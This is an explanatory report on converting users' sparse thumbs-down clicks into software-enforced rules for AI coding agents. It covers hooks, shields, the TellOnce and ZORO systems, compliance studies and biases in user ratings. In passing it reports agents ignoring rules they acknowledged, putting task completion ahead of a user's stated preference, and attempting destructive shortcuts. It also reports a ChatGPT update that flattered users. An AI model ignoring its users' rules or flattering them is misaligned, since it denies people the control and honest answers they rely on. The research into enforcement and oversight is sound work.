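# Turning Sparse User Disapproval into Hard Constraints on AI Agents

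## What it means to turn disapproval into an enforced rule

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many AI products show users thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some recent tools turn a thumbs-down into a rule that stops the agent from repeating whatever the user disliked. A click contains far less information than a rule needs, so software or a person has to supply the rest.

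Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. The agent edits three files, runs the tests, deletes a cache folder of intermediate results that the build can regenerate, and pushes (uploads) its changes to the repository the developer shares with colleagues. The developer clicks thumbs-down without leaving a comment.

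Each step in that sequence is a tool call, in which the model proposes a single action and separate software executes it. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that holds agents to written procedures, defines a tool call as a pair α = (t, a), where t is the tool and a its arguments. In the deletion, t is the command and a is the path of the cache folder. The paper defines the agent as a function from the history h (the task plus every call and result so far) to a probability for each possible next call. The same request can therefore lead to a different sequence on another run. Because the model only proposes calls, the software can refuse one before it runs.

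The thumbs-down is binary feedback, a single bit that gives no reason. It is also sparse, because most of an agent's actions get no rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of language model users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An exposure is one occasion when the agent took an action the user could have rated. The build repair contains six exposures and one bit of feedback.

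### Three uses of a thumbs-down

Developers can use the click as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In the process that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to those signals. It withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on labels that marked single outputs as desirable or undesirable. This matched or beat a standard method that needs pairs of ranked outputs, at sizes from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The production system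 in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) chooses which responses to train on with a classifier that predicts thumbs-ups.

The click can also become text that the model reads later. Software stores a sentence such as "do not delete the cache folder" for future sessions, and the model's weights do not change. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job*, using simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. After each conversation the agent received one bit, success or failure, and wrote its own lesson. After a failure, the lesson could record only what to avoid, because the agent did not know what would have worked. The success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When a failed agent also received the correct sequence of actions, the rate reached 2.6 times the baseline. The bit came from an automatic comparison with the right answer and was always correct, so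 the experiment did not test how well such lessons work when some verdicts are wrong.

A model can read such a note and still act against it. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes the agent's stored notes as "context, not enforced configuration". *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a user's full list of preferences, and the models satisfied 55% of the checks that applied. Training and stored text are both soft signals, meaning that they change the probability of a behaviour without ruling it out.

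A hard constraint is a rule that software outside the model enforces and that stops any matching action, whatever its expected benefit. In Claude Code, a user can set one up with a hook, a small script that runs before each tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code passes the proposed call to the script, and if the script exits with a particular code, Claude Code cancels the call and sends the model the reason. The documentation's example script blocks any command containing "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The script blocks the command even when there is an excellent reason for the deletion.

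### Reward and constraint in formal terms

Write π_ref(α | h) for the probability that the model proposes call α after history h, before it has learned anything from feedback, and r(h, α) for the reward that training attaches to that call. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a charge for drifting away from π_ref; a constant β > 0 sets the size of the charge. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the solution for a model's text outputs, and a tool call is one such output:

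$$\pi^*(\alpha \mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\alpha \mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(h,\alpha)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here Z(h) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a thumbs-down lowers the reward for deleting the cache folder by Δ. The odds of that call then shrink by a factor of exp(Δ/β). If the model would have deleted the folder half the time and Δ is three times β, the odds fall from 1:1 to about 1:20, and the probability from 50% to about 5%. No finite Δ brings it to zero. Other terms in the reward can also offset the penalty. In a later task where deletion earns an extra 3β because it fixes the build faster, the two amounts cancel and the probability of deletion returns to 50%.

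A hard constraint leaves the reward alone and changes which calls can happen. Let F(h) be the set of calls that the rules forbid after history h. Research on reinforcement learning calls a filter of this kind a shield. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, multiply the probability of each action by one if it is safe and by zero if it is not, and then rescale what remains:

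$$\pi_F(\alpha \mid h) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha \in F(h) \\[4pt] \dfrac{\pi(\alpha \mid h)}{1-\pi(F(h) \mid h)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent that deleted the folder half the time now never does, and each of its other calls becomes twice as likely. If the rules forbid every available call, there is no probability left to rescale, so the designer has to supply a default action. A hook only approximates this rescaling, because its refusal is added to the history and changes what the model proposes next.

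An intermediate kind of rule allows occasional violations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem of maximising reward while keeping the expected total of some cost at or below a limit ε. If each deletion of the cache folder counts as a cost of one, then with ε = 0.1 the agent may delete it once in ten tasks on average, which the survey calls a soft constraint. With ε = 0 the constraint is hard, and the agent may never delete the folder, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if every one of them is zero.

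The zero applies to F(h) as written in the software, which may differ from what the user meant. For example, Anthropic warns that a hook attached to Claude Code's file-editing tools does not run when the agent edits a file through a shell command. The formula also depends on somebody having filled F(h) correctly. Shperberg and colleagues assume that each action arrives with a true label, safe or catastrophic, in which case a simple table of past mistakes never blocks a safe action or lets a recorded mistake happen again.

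A thumbs-down meets neither half of that assumption. It gives one label to six actions, and the label may be wrong. The exact situation is also unlikely to recur, because the repository will have changed by next week, so a useful rule has to cover similar cases. Shperberg and colleagues concede that a shield that generalises this way can forbid safe actions and can even allow an old mistake to happen again. A false block occurs when an enforced rule stops an action it should have allowed.

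### The stages between click and block

| Stage | What happens | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The user clicks, and software records the verdict. | The click may express annoyance at a slow server or a clumsy reply, and concern no action at all. |
| Attribution | Software or a person decides which action the user disliked. | Misattribution: an action takes the blame for disapproval that another action, or something outside the agent, caused. |
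| Wording | The blamed action becomes a general rule with a scope, the set of situations in which it applies. | The scope may be so wide that it catches harmless actions, or so narrow that the rule never applies again. |
| Promotion | A candidate rule becomes an enforced one. | A single accidental click may bind the agent, or a high threshold may let the harm recur first. |
| Enforcement | Software compares each proposed call with the rule and stops the matches. | The check may produce a false block, or miss the same act in a different form. |
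| Revision | The user or the software corrects, suspends or deletes the rule. | A rule may outlive its reason, or someone may delete one that still prevents harm. |

An error in one row of this table carries into the rows below it. If the attribution is wrong, careful wording and reliable enforcement only make the agent obey the wrong rule more consistently. A correct rule can also stop being useful. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five old agent failures with and without the fixes that had followed them. The current model completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not recur even without the fix. The study covers one person's repository with three runs per condition, so it shows that rules can become obsolete within weeks but gives little evidence of how often they do.

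In the build repair, attribution alone leaves a great deal open. The user may have objected to any one of the six actions or to any combination of them, which makes 63 possibilities before anyone has chosen a word of the rule. The click could justify each of these:

- never delete this cache folder;
- never delete any folder without asking;
- never push without the user's approval;
- never push until the tests have passed;
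- never edit one particular file among the three, perhaps the build configuration;
- never change more than two files to repair a build;
- never run the full test suite, which may be slow or expensive;
- no rule at all, because the user disliked the closing message, or because the build failed again for a reason that had nothing to do with the agent.

The candidate rules differ greatly in how much harm a mistaken one would do. A needless ban on deleting one cache folder will seldom matter, but a needless ban on pushing blocks the last step of nearly every later task. The rules also differ in what information the software needs to enforce them. It can enforce "never push" by matching a pattern against the proposed command, but "never push until the tests have passed" also requires a record of earlier steps. Anand and colleagues make the same point with a travel agent that must check a distance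 before it books, so the same booking is a violation before the check and correct after it.

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) prints the record of a rule that came from a written comment. The record includes a scope (new internal web clients), a constraint (add each client to a particular security policy), a rationale (otherwise validation fails when the program runs) and an origin (a human reviewer's comment about the missing entry). A bare thumbs-down would supply only the origin and the date, so somebody would have to guess the scope, the constraint and the rationale.

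### Tools in use and the evidence about them

ThumbGate, an open-source tool, turns thumbs-downs on coding agents into checks that run before a tool call. It also asks users to explain each thumbs-down in a sentence, and by default it warns about most matching calls instead of blocking them. Cursor reports that Bugbot, a code reviewer that learns partly from downvotes, has more than 44,000 learned rules, but these rules instruct the reviewing model and do not block anything. Writing prohibitions by hand is more common. In a survey of 99 practitioners that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, 78% of developers had changed an agent's rules to correct its errors, most often by adding a ban.

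There is little direct evidence on turning bare thumbs-downs into enforced rules. In one of the closest experiments, Tablan and colleagues used one-bit feedback that was always correct, and it became advice to the model rather than an enforced rule. In another, Zhou and colleagues built enforced checks, but from written corrections and mostly with simulated users. Their system ties every rule to what the user wrote and leaves a rule inactive if its meaning stays unclear, so it would produce no rule from the click on the build repair.

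Much therefore has to be inferred from related practices. Corrections written in words show what happens to a rule once its content is known, but they probably make a bare click look more useful than it is, because a click lacks that content. RLHF uses the same noisy one-bit signal but pools it over many users, so one careless click barely changes the model, whereas a rule may rest on that click alone. Recommender systems, which choose videos or products for each user, have long worked with sparse likes and dislikes from individuals. A wrong guess there usually means the user misses a video they would have enjoyed, while a wrong rule in a coding agent can stop the work.

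## Why corrections are turned into enforced checks

Agents can ignore written reminders. This helps when a reminder makes no sense, since enforcing a wrong rule can stop the work, but agents also ignore reminders that make sense. For example, a user tells a coding agent to delete its debug files before finishing. The agent agrees and software saves the correction, but a week later the agent leaves debug files behind again. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap because the agent has access to the correction but does not comply with it.

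### Measuring the gap

The study used 32 transcripts of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. These yielded 142 records, each pairing a correction with agent behaviour that had violated it. Nineteen records became test tasks, and the other 123 supplied the information about the user that was available to the agent. The tasks covered only preferences that had repeatedly caused friction, excluded near-duplicates, and had to make sense without the original conversation. Their prompts left out the preferences being tested. The tasks contained 29 preference checks, and an agent passed a check only if its final reply or the files it left behind respected the preference.

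Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had | Preference checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task prompt alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory system for agents | 42.5% |
| All 29 of the user's rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scope and criteria, checked during execution | 70.1% |

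Removing the irrelevant rules made no difference, so a crowded list was not the problem. Checking the work against the same rules added 16 percentage points, or about 28 of the 174 combinations of model and check. The checked rules also stated more precisely when they applied, so the gain may not come from checking alone. In many of the remaining failures, the agent acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in its plan, then did not follow it. In others, it treated the preference as less important than finishing the task. All 29 checks reflect one person's habits, so the percentages may not hold for anyone else.

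Ordinary software projects show a similar gap. Many keep an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of a session. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of these files contain at least one rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) matched such files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents made while the files were in force. A language model wrote a small script to test each instruction. Average compliance across 2,053 instructions was 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. If that split is real, repeating an ignored instruction will rarely help.

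The typical instruction had only three relevant commits, which makes extreme scores likely by chance, but 86.2% of instructions with at least five still scored either 0% or 100%. The scripts are a more serious weakness. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them by hand and found that only 71.3% tested what the instruction asked for. The most common fault was treating an example in the instruction, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. This makes agents look less obedient than they are when the scripts are used for measurement, and it would cause false blocks if they were used as enforced checks.

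Rules that come from disapproval may be especially hard to convey as text. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that agents readily follow rules that add a step, such as running a verification or disclosing that an AI wrote the code, but not rules that would undo their work. The paper's explanation is that a stronger model is better at finishing the task, while following a rule of restraint means not finishing it. Users give a thumbs-down to object to something the agent did, so the resulting rule will usually be one of restraint.

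### Whether a better instruction file would help

One could try writing the configuration file better before building checks. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested the usual advice for writing these files in a controlled experiment with 1,650 Claude Code sessions. Agents had to follow a trivial instruction to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". No agent ever did this without the instruction, and a program could detect the comment reliably, so every omission was a failure to comply rather than a failure to understand.

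The experiment varied four features of the files:

- **Length.** Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file.
- **Position.** It was 67.7% with the instruction at the top of a 250-line file and 61.8% with it at the bottom.
- **Number of files.** It was 67.7% with one file, 68.2% with two and 61.7% with four.
- **Contradiction.** It was 63.7% without a conflicting instruction in a second file and 64.1% with one.

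McMillan found no statistically detectable effect of file length, contradiction, position or number of files. For length and contradiction, a Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence of no effect within the range tested. For position and number of files, the data rule out only effects larger than about six points. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because it says longer files reduce adherence, but McMillan's results do not support this claim for files up to 500 lines.

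The task made far more difference. Agents complied in 71.3% of functions when they built a new analytics page and in 45.1% when they reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% for each further function. Over ten functions, the odds would fall to about 56% of their starting value (0.944¹⁰ ≈ 0.56), taking an agent from 67% compliance to about 53%. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed none overall. McMillan noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs an independent test.

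Agents that omitted the required comment typically first did so at the fourth function, and they still complied 55% of the time afterwards. Even in sessions where the agent had explicitly acknowledged the instruction, 28% of functions lacked the comment. This inconsistency is the strongest argument for a check outside the model, since a script that runs before every tool call applies the same test every time. The script also does not depend on what remains in the model's context. Anthropic warns that Claude Code summarises conversations that grow too long, and that the summary can lose important details.

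McMillan's sessions used only Claude models and two codebases, and each ran from a single prompt. A rule requiring a harmless comment is also easy to follow, and agents could comply less often with a rule that gets in the way of the task.

### How TellOnce builds a check

TellOnce, the system Zhou and colleagues built to close the gap, starts from what the user writes. Suppose that instead of giving a thumbs-down, the developer whose build the agent repaired had typed, "In this repository, don't push until I've seen the changes, unless it's only documentation."

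A language model first reads that message alone and decides whether it might contain a correction, leaning towards yes when unsure. A second model call uses the recent conversation to work out what "the changes" means. It lists what the user rejects and what remains acceptable, quoting the message exactly. It can use the conversation to interpret the user's words, but not to add requirements the user never stated.

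The system then decides whether the request should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires with the task, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a lasting rule after a single statement. The developer's message names the repository, so the rule applies there, and it keeps the exception for documentation. If the behaviour or scope remains unclear, the system creates no lasting rule. In a test on 192 constructed instructions, it rejected all 48 temporary ones and held back all 24 with vague triggers. It accepted 113 of the 120 lasting ones but preserved the full meaning of only 105, so it lost or distorted one lasting request in eight.

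Next it compares the new rule with the stored ones, and may reuse, revise or replace a stored rule or add a new one. It chose the right kind of update for 15 of 16 real corrections, but also identified the right existing rule in only 13. Most mistakes occurred when several stored rules were similar.

A compiler, the part that turns rules into checks, then gives each rule one of four outcomes:

- **A check in ordinary code.** This is available only for rules that apply everywhere, without conditions or exceptions, and in only three forms: required fields in a structured reply, a word limit, or a match with a fixed value.
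- **A check by a language model.** The model receives the rule, written criteria and the evidence it needs.
- **Guidance.** The rule is clear but has no dependable check, so the agent sees it as text.
- **Inactive.** The meaning is ambiguous, so the agent never sees the rule and nothing enforces it.

The developer's rule about pushing has a scope, a condition and an exception, so checking a push against it requires a language model. Software outside the agent would still block the push, but it would rely on this second model's judgement, which can also be wrong.

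Before activating a check, the compiler writes three to nine test cases that cover compliance, violation and situations where the rule does not apply. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers. The system then runs the check on every case, and it rejects the check if there is a single disagreement at either stage. After three failed revisions, the rule falls back to guidance or becomes inactive.

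Many rules never get a check because the necessary evidence is not available when the check would run. A check that runs before an action cannot inspect a file the action has yet to create. A checker needs both the old text and the new to tell whether an edit preserved an explanatory comment. In a test with 31 correctly specified rules, 19 could not be decided from the observable events, and the compiler correctly declined all 19. Eight of the other 12 got a validated check, so only about a quarter of the rules became enforceable, although none was ambiguous.

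In later tasks, the system selects the rules that apply and shows them to the agent, with a reminder that the user's current instructions take precedence. As the number of stored rules rose from 47 to 497, the share of relevant rules the system found fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. The checks then run at three points. Before a tool call, the system can block the action. After the agent writes a file, the system can prompt it to make a correction but cannot undo the write. Before the final reply, the system can prompt the agent to revise it.

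A verdict of "unknown" never blocks anything. The agent may appeal once per delivery by presenting evidence to another model call. After three requests for revision, the system lets the answer through and records the violation. Refusing a tool call is therefore the only hard constraint, and the other interventions only pressure the agent to revise. In a test on 48 files and replies, the model-based checker missed one of the 24 that violated the rules and wrongly flagged two of the 24 that complied. That 8% false-positive rate may be tolerable for a request to revise, but it would be a nuisance in a check that could block every push.

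### Separating the checks from the rules

The main experiments used two benchmarks: ClawArena, in which an agent answers questions and edits files while its information changes, and the travel-planning part of MemoryArena. Three simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences, corrected the agents during learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze what each system had learned and gave the systems new tasks without further corrections. The violation rate is the share of questions on which the answer or file broke at least one preference.

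The table compares TellOnce against an agent with no memory, PGMem (the best competing memory system), and a version that shows TellOnce's selected rules as text without checking that they are followed. The task scores measure how often the agent solved the benchmark's own problem.

| Benchmark and model | Violations: no memory | PGMem | Selected rules as text | Full TellOnce | Task score: no memory → TellOnce |
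|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% | 77.4 → 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% | 77.8 → 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% | 74.0 → 72.9 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 57.5 → 56.3 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% | 93.3 → 91.7 |
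| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% | 53.7 → 53.4 |

Most of the improvement over no memory came from showing the model the rules as text. On ClawArena, showing GPT-5.6 Luna the selected rules cut violations by 50 points, and checking cut them by another 15. On MemoryArena, checking added at most 2.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 on ClawArena is the exception, with text cutting violations by 14 points and checking by 16. Showing only the relevant rules instead of all of them helped by 1.0 to 4.8 points. So the case for checks is strongest when a model is shown a good rule and still does not follow it.

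Task scores barely changed, falling in five of the six settings by no more than 1.6 points. This is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about hard bans, because a disputed reply still reached the user after three attempts. The averages also come from only three simulated users, who differed a good deal from one another. For GPT-5.6 Luna on ClawArena, the standard deviation across users was 16 points with rules as text and 7.5 with full TellOnce. TellOnce also used more computation, which the comparison did not control for.

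The released TellOnce plug-in for Claude Code provides less enforcement than the experiments had. It runs its checks when the agent is about to stop, and if a language model finds a violation, the plug-in produces an alert for later instead of blocking.

### Gains and losses in other enforcement systems

*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes a coding agent submit evidence for each strict rule before it can mark a step complete. In 36 sessions, agents followed 51% of rules when these were only text and 80% under the full system. The gain was largest for rules about how to work, such as asking before a destructive action, where compliance rose from 35% to 87%. Compliance with rules about the code itself rose less, from 59% to 75%, probably because an agent can already learn much of a project's style from the existing files. It can't learn from those files that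 the user wants to approve deletions. The larger gain is more relevant here because complaints about an agent's actions often concern rules about how to work. Enforcement used about four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the share of requested features that worked did not change significantly.

Zoro did much worse as a comparison system in the TellOnce experiments, where its violation rate on ClawArena was within a point of the rate with no memory. People had written the rules for Zoro's own evaluation, but there it had to learn them from corrections. This may explain the result, since enforcement cannot help with a preference that the system never captured.

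Blocking an action can even help the agent finish its task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied a simulated airline whose booking tools carried out any well-formed request, including ones the airline's policy forbade. They added four small programs that checked each proposed change against the policy and the database. The success rate of gpt-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. The success rate of the stronger gpt-5.2 rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that experiment was not repeated. The blocked action would often have made the task fail. But gpt-4o-mini still failed two-thirds of the tasks where a check blocked an action, because the agent does not learn from a refusal what it should do instead.

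Nearly all of the gain came from a single check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it fired. Only 5% of another check's blocks were correct, even though Reddy and colleagues had a complete written policy to work from.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) provides counterevidence from newer models. It tested coding agents with temptations such as a destructive shortcut, using a software gate to block forbidden requests. The agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of 90 steps, and the gate stopped all five attempts. Three occurred without a rules file and two with one, too few to show whether the file helped. Where agents already avoid an action, a block adds little in most sessions. However, training may well have taught these models to avoid destructive shortcuts, but it cannot have taught them that one developer wants to approve every push.

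The same experiment shows that obeying a rule can make an agent's work worse. The rules file told agents to do exactly what the task asked, and also to add idempotency keys (labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice). On these tasks the two instructions conflicted. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. An enforced check for the keys would have pushed all four agents towards the same mistake.

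### From worded corrections to bare clicks

Every successful system in this section started from written text, whether a policy, a rules file or a typed correction. The simulated users in the TellOnce experiments also had many chances to provide it. They could correct the agent once after each question, up to 240 times on ClawArena and 211 times on MemoryArena.

A test by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the words of a correction add information that is hard to predict. They compared their simulator with five AI researchers at 790 moments in real conversations, in 357 of which the researcher had corrected the agent. The simulator was good at predicting when a correction would come. It gave feedback at 95% of those moments and stayed silent at 94% of the others. It was much worse at predicting what the correction would be about. Even with the conversation and a profile of preferences, its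 feedback matched the preference behind the researcher's correction in only 67% of cases. A thumbs-down conveys only that the user disapproves, which the simulator could already predict well.

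## What a thumbs-down does and does not say

A thumbs-down measures whether the user objects to what the agent did. Most of the time users don't click, so their reaction goes unmeasured. When they do, the click can be wrong by accident, as when a finger slips, or biased, as when people mark down answers that are correct but unwelcome. Collecting more clicks reduces the effect of accidental errors but doesn't correct the bias.

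### How often users rate, and which users

The figures closest to the build repair come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. The logs covered 372 developers who had each made more than ten requests. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), or about one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per developer every four months. Only 2% of conversations contained any rating.

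Feedback rates elsewhere are also low. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). On a public website where an AI system reviews research papers, users voted on 2.5% of 27,587 comments (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026). Customers of a consumer-goods company rated 6% of 8,880 support conversations (Hong and Potteiger, *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, 2026).

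People who rate differ from people who stay silent, but not always in the same direction. Hong and Potteiger had GPT-4.1 read every support transcript and predict the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. The predictions averaged 3.62 for conversations that customers had rated and 2.91 for the rest, so the silent customers seem to have been less satisfied. For the rated conversations, the predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.65. Nobody can check the predictions for the silent customers. The company that published the study also supplied the software that made the predictions.

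*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) assumes instead that dissatisfied users of language models are more likely to click. It cites a product where the feedback implied 34% quality but the true figure was estimated at 83%, though this example comes from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote. On the paper-reviewing site, likes outnumbered dislikes by 407 to 283.

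Frequent users may also give a disproportionate share of feedback. In a survey about chat assistants, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 81% of people who completed every section were daily users, compared with 29% of those who stopped partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 of those who stopped partway had rated it.

### Why more clicks do not reveal the bias

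Let q be the share of an agent's actions that users are content with. Let r₊ be the chance that a contented user clicks thumbs-up, and r₋ the chance that a discontented one clicks thumbs-down. Over n exposures, Morandi and Viswanathan's model gives these expected numbers of thumbs-ups U and thumbs-downs D:

$$U = n\,q\,r_+ \qquad\qquad D = n\,(1-q)\,r_-$$

The software records only n, U and D, which gives two equations for three unknowns. Suppose 10,000 exposures bring 50 thumbs-ups and 100 thumbs-downs. Users may be content with half the actions, clicking 1% of the time when pleased and 2% when displeased. They could also be content with 90% of the actions, clicking about 0.56% of the time when pleased and 10% when displeased. Both explanations fit the counts equally well, and a million exposures with the same click rates would not distinguish them.

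Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users who clicked selectively on a public dataset of model answers, and used GPT-4's scores as a proxy for true quality. The raw share of positive clicks differed from that quality measure by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models without firm outside information about clicking habits were off by 22 to 33 points, while one that started from rough estimates of those habits was off by 4 to 13. Those estimates had been tuned to the simulator, so the error could be larger in a real product. A more direct remedy is to have people judge a small sample of interactions and compare their verdicts with the clicks.

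In the same model, silence is weak evidence that a user approves. With click rates of 1% and 2%, a user who is content with an action stays silent 99% of the time, and one who objects stays silent 98% of the time. If each exposure is independent, an agent that has deleted the cache folder twenty times without complaint should lower its odds that the developer objects by only 18%, because (0.98/0.99)²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

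### Random errors and consistent ones

Some bad ratings are probably slips. Hong and Potteiger read the transcripts of 83 conversations where the customer's rating differed from the predicted rating by at least two points. In six of them, the customer had been cooperative or even complimentary and then given the lowest score. Those six are under 2% of the 385 ratings they compared, but all six were complaints, so slips must make up a larger share of complaints than of ratings overall.

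Repeated ratings quickly reduce the effect of accidental clicks. If a user accidentally clicks thumbs-down on 2% of the harmless actions they rate, and the accidents are independent, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 2,500. Mood is harder to average out because one bad afternoon can produce several thumbs-downs. Nam and colleagues list stress and personality among the influences on what developers express, though they did not measure either. Collecting ratings on different days would help with stress, but a person's personality will affect all of their ratings.

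Collecting more thumbs-downs does not remove a bias that affects every click. Refusals are the clearest experimental example. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 AI responses each. Some responses were correct, some were deliberately false, and most participants also saw refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A short explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare, but not when they were frequent. If developers react the same way, an agent that admits it cannot find the fault will get more thumbs-downs than one that pushes a plausible but wrong repair.

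The same bias appeared in Meta's data. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages would receive a heart, and it sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores. Using a simple classifier to remove unsafe examples from the training data barely helped. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a better-known case of users rewarding what pleases them.

Users also reject correct criticism. On the paper-reviewing site, a language model sorted the 283 downvoted comments by the likely reason for the vote:

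| Likely reason for the downvote | Share |
|---|---|
| The comment flagged something that was not a problem | 38.5% |
| The point was correct but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The point was valid but trivial | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded unreasonable detail | 15.2% |
| The system had misread the file | 6.4% |

The researchers checked a sample by hand and thought that some of the correct points were also minor. Most downvotes therefore had a good reason, but perhaps one in five went to a comment that was right. Each vote concerned a single comment, so these users had a much simpler judgment to make than a developer who rates a whole task. Users also marked 41% of the comments they disliked as resolved, against 24% of those they liked. They probably used the "resolved" button to dismiss comments as well as to record fixes, so people can use even a clearly labelled button for a second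 purpose.

A good decision can also get a bad rating because of its result. Suppose the agent deletes the cache folder, the build server then fails, and the developer loses an afternoon. The deletion was reasonable given what the agent knew, but the developer may still blame the agent. Nobody can tell from the rating alone whether the user was judging the decision or the result. In 29 of the conversations that Hong and Potteiger read, the assistant did not solve the problem but the customer still rated it well above the prediction, apparently for handling the request properly. In 23 others, the assistant was fluent and polite but only partly finished the task, and the customer rated it well below the prediction.

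Timing also affects ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-ups at an above-average rate, but the rate was well below average where the transcript showed that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted. The lower rate is unsurprising because those transcripts often contained expressions of regret, but it suggests that people who give a rating before they see the consequences may approve of things they later regret. Similarly, a developer may approve a push and discover days later what it broke.

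Evidence on delay and effort is weaker. Hong and Potteiger found that ratings fell as the effort required of the customer rose, with a correlation of −0.54. But their effort scores closely tracked their overall satisfaction scores, so the study doesn't show whether customers were annoyed by the effort or disappointed with the result. If users do penalize delay, that matters for coding agents because slow steps are often the careful ones. A developer who dislikes waiting for the full test suite may mark down every task in which the agent runs it.

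| Source of error | Example in the build repair | Do more ratings from this developer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The developer meant to click thumbs-up. | Yes, even one or two more. |
| Mood | The developer had just come out of a bad meeting. | Yes, if they come from different days. |
| Bad luck | The build server failed after a harmless deletion. | Partly. Luck evens out over many occasions, but a rule may follow the first. |
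| Unwelcome truth | The agent reported that the developer's own change had caused the fault. | No. The developer will dislike it every time. |
| Delay or cost | The full test suite took forty minutes. | No, for the same reason. |
| Selective rating | The developer clicks only when annoyed. | No. Somebody has to ask about the unrated actions. |

### Feedback in ordinary conversation

Users also give feedback in the conversation itself, for example by repeating a request or pointing out a mistake. An automatic analysis of Google's logs found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share that users rated. If software could detect these reactions reliably, it would depend less on rating buttons.

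Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested this idea at New York University with two public collections of chat logs. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which users could access free in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS contains conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The researchers took 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. A message could contain praise, no feedback or one of four kinds of complaint:

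- rephrasing the original request;
- saying that the answer was wrong;
- saying that it was wrong and how to correct it;
- asking for information that the answer had left out.

Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 on whether it was praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 on the full set of labels. So people who had read the same guidelines usually agreed on whether a message was a complaint, but agreed less on what kind it was.

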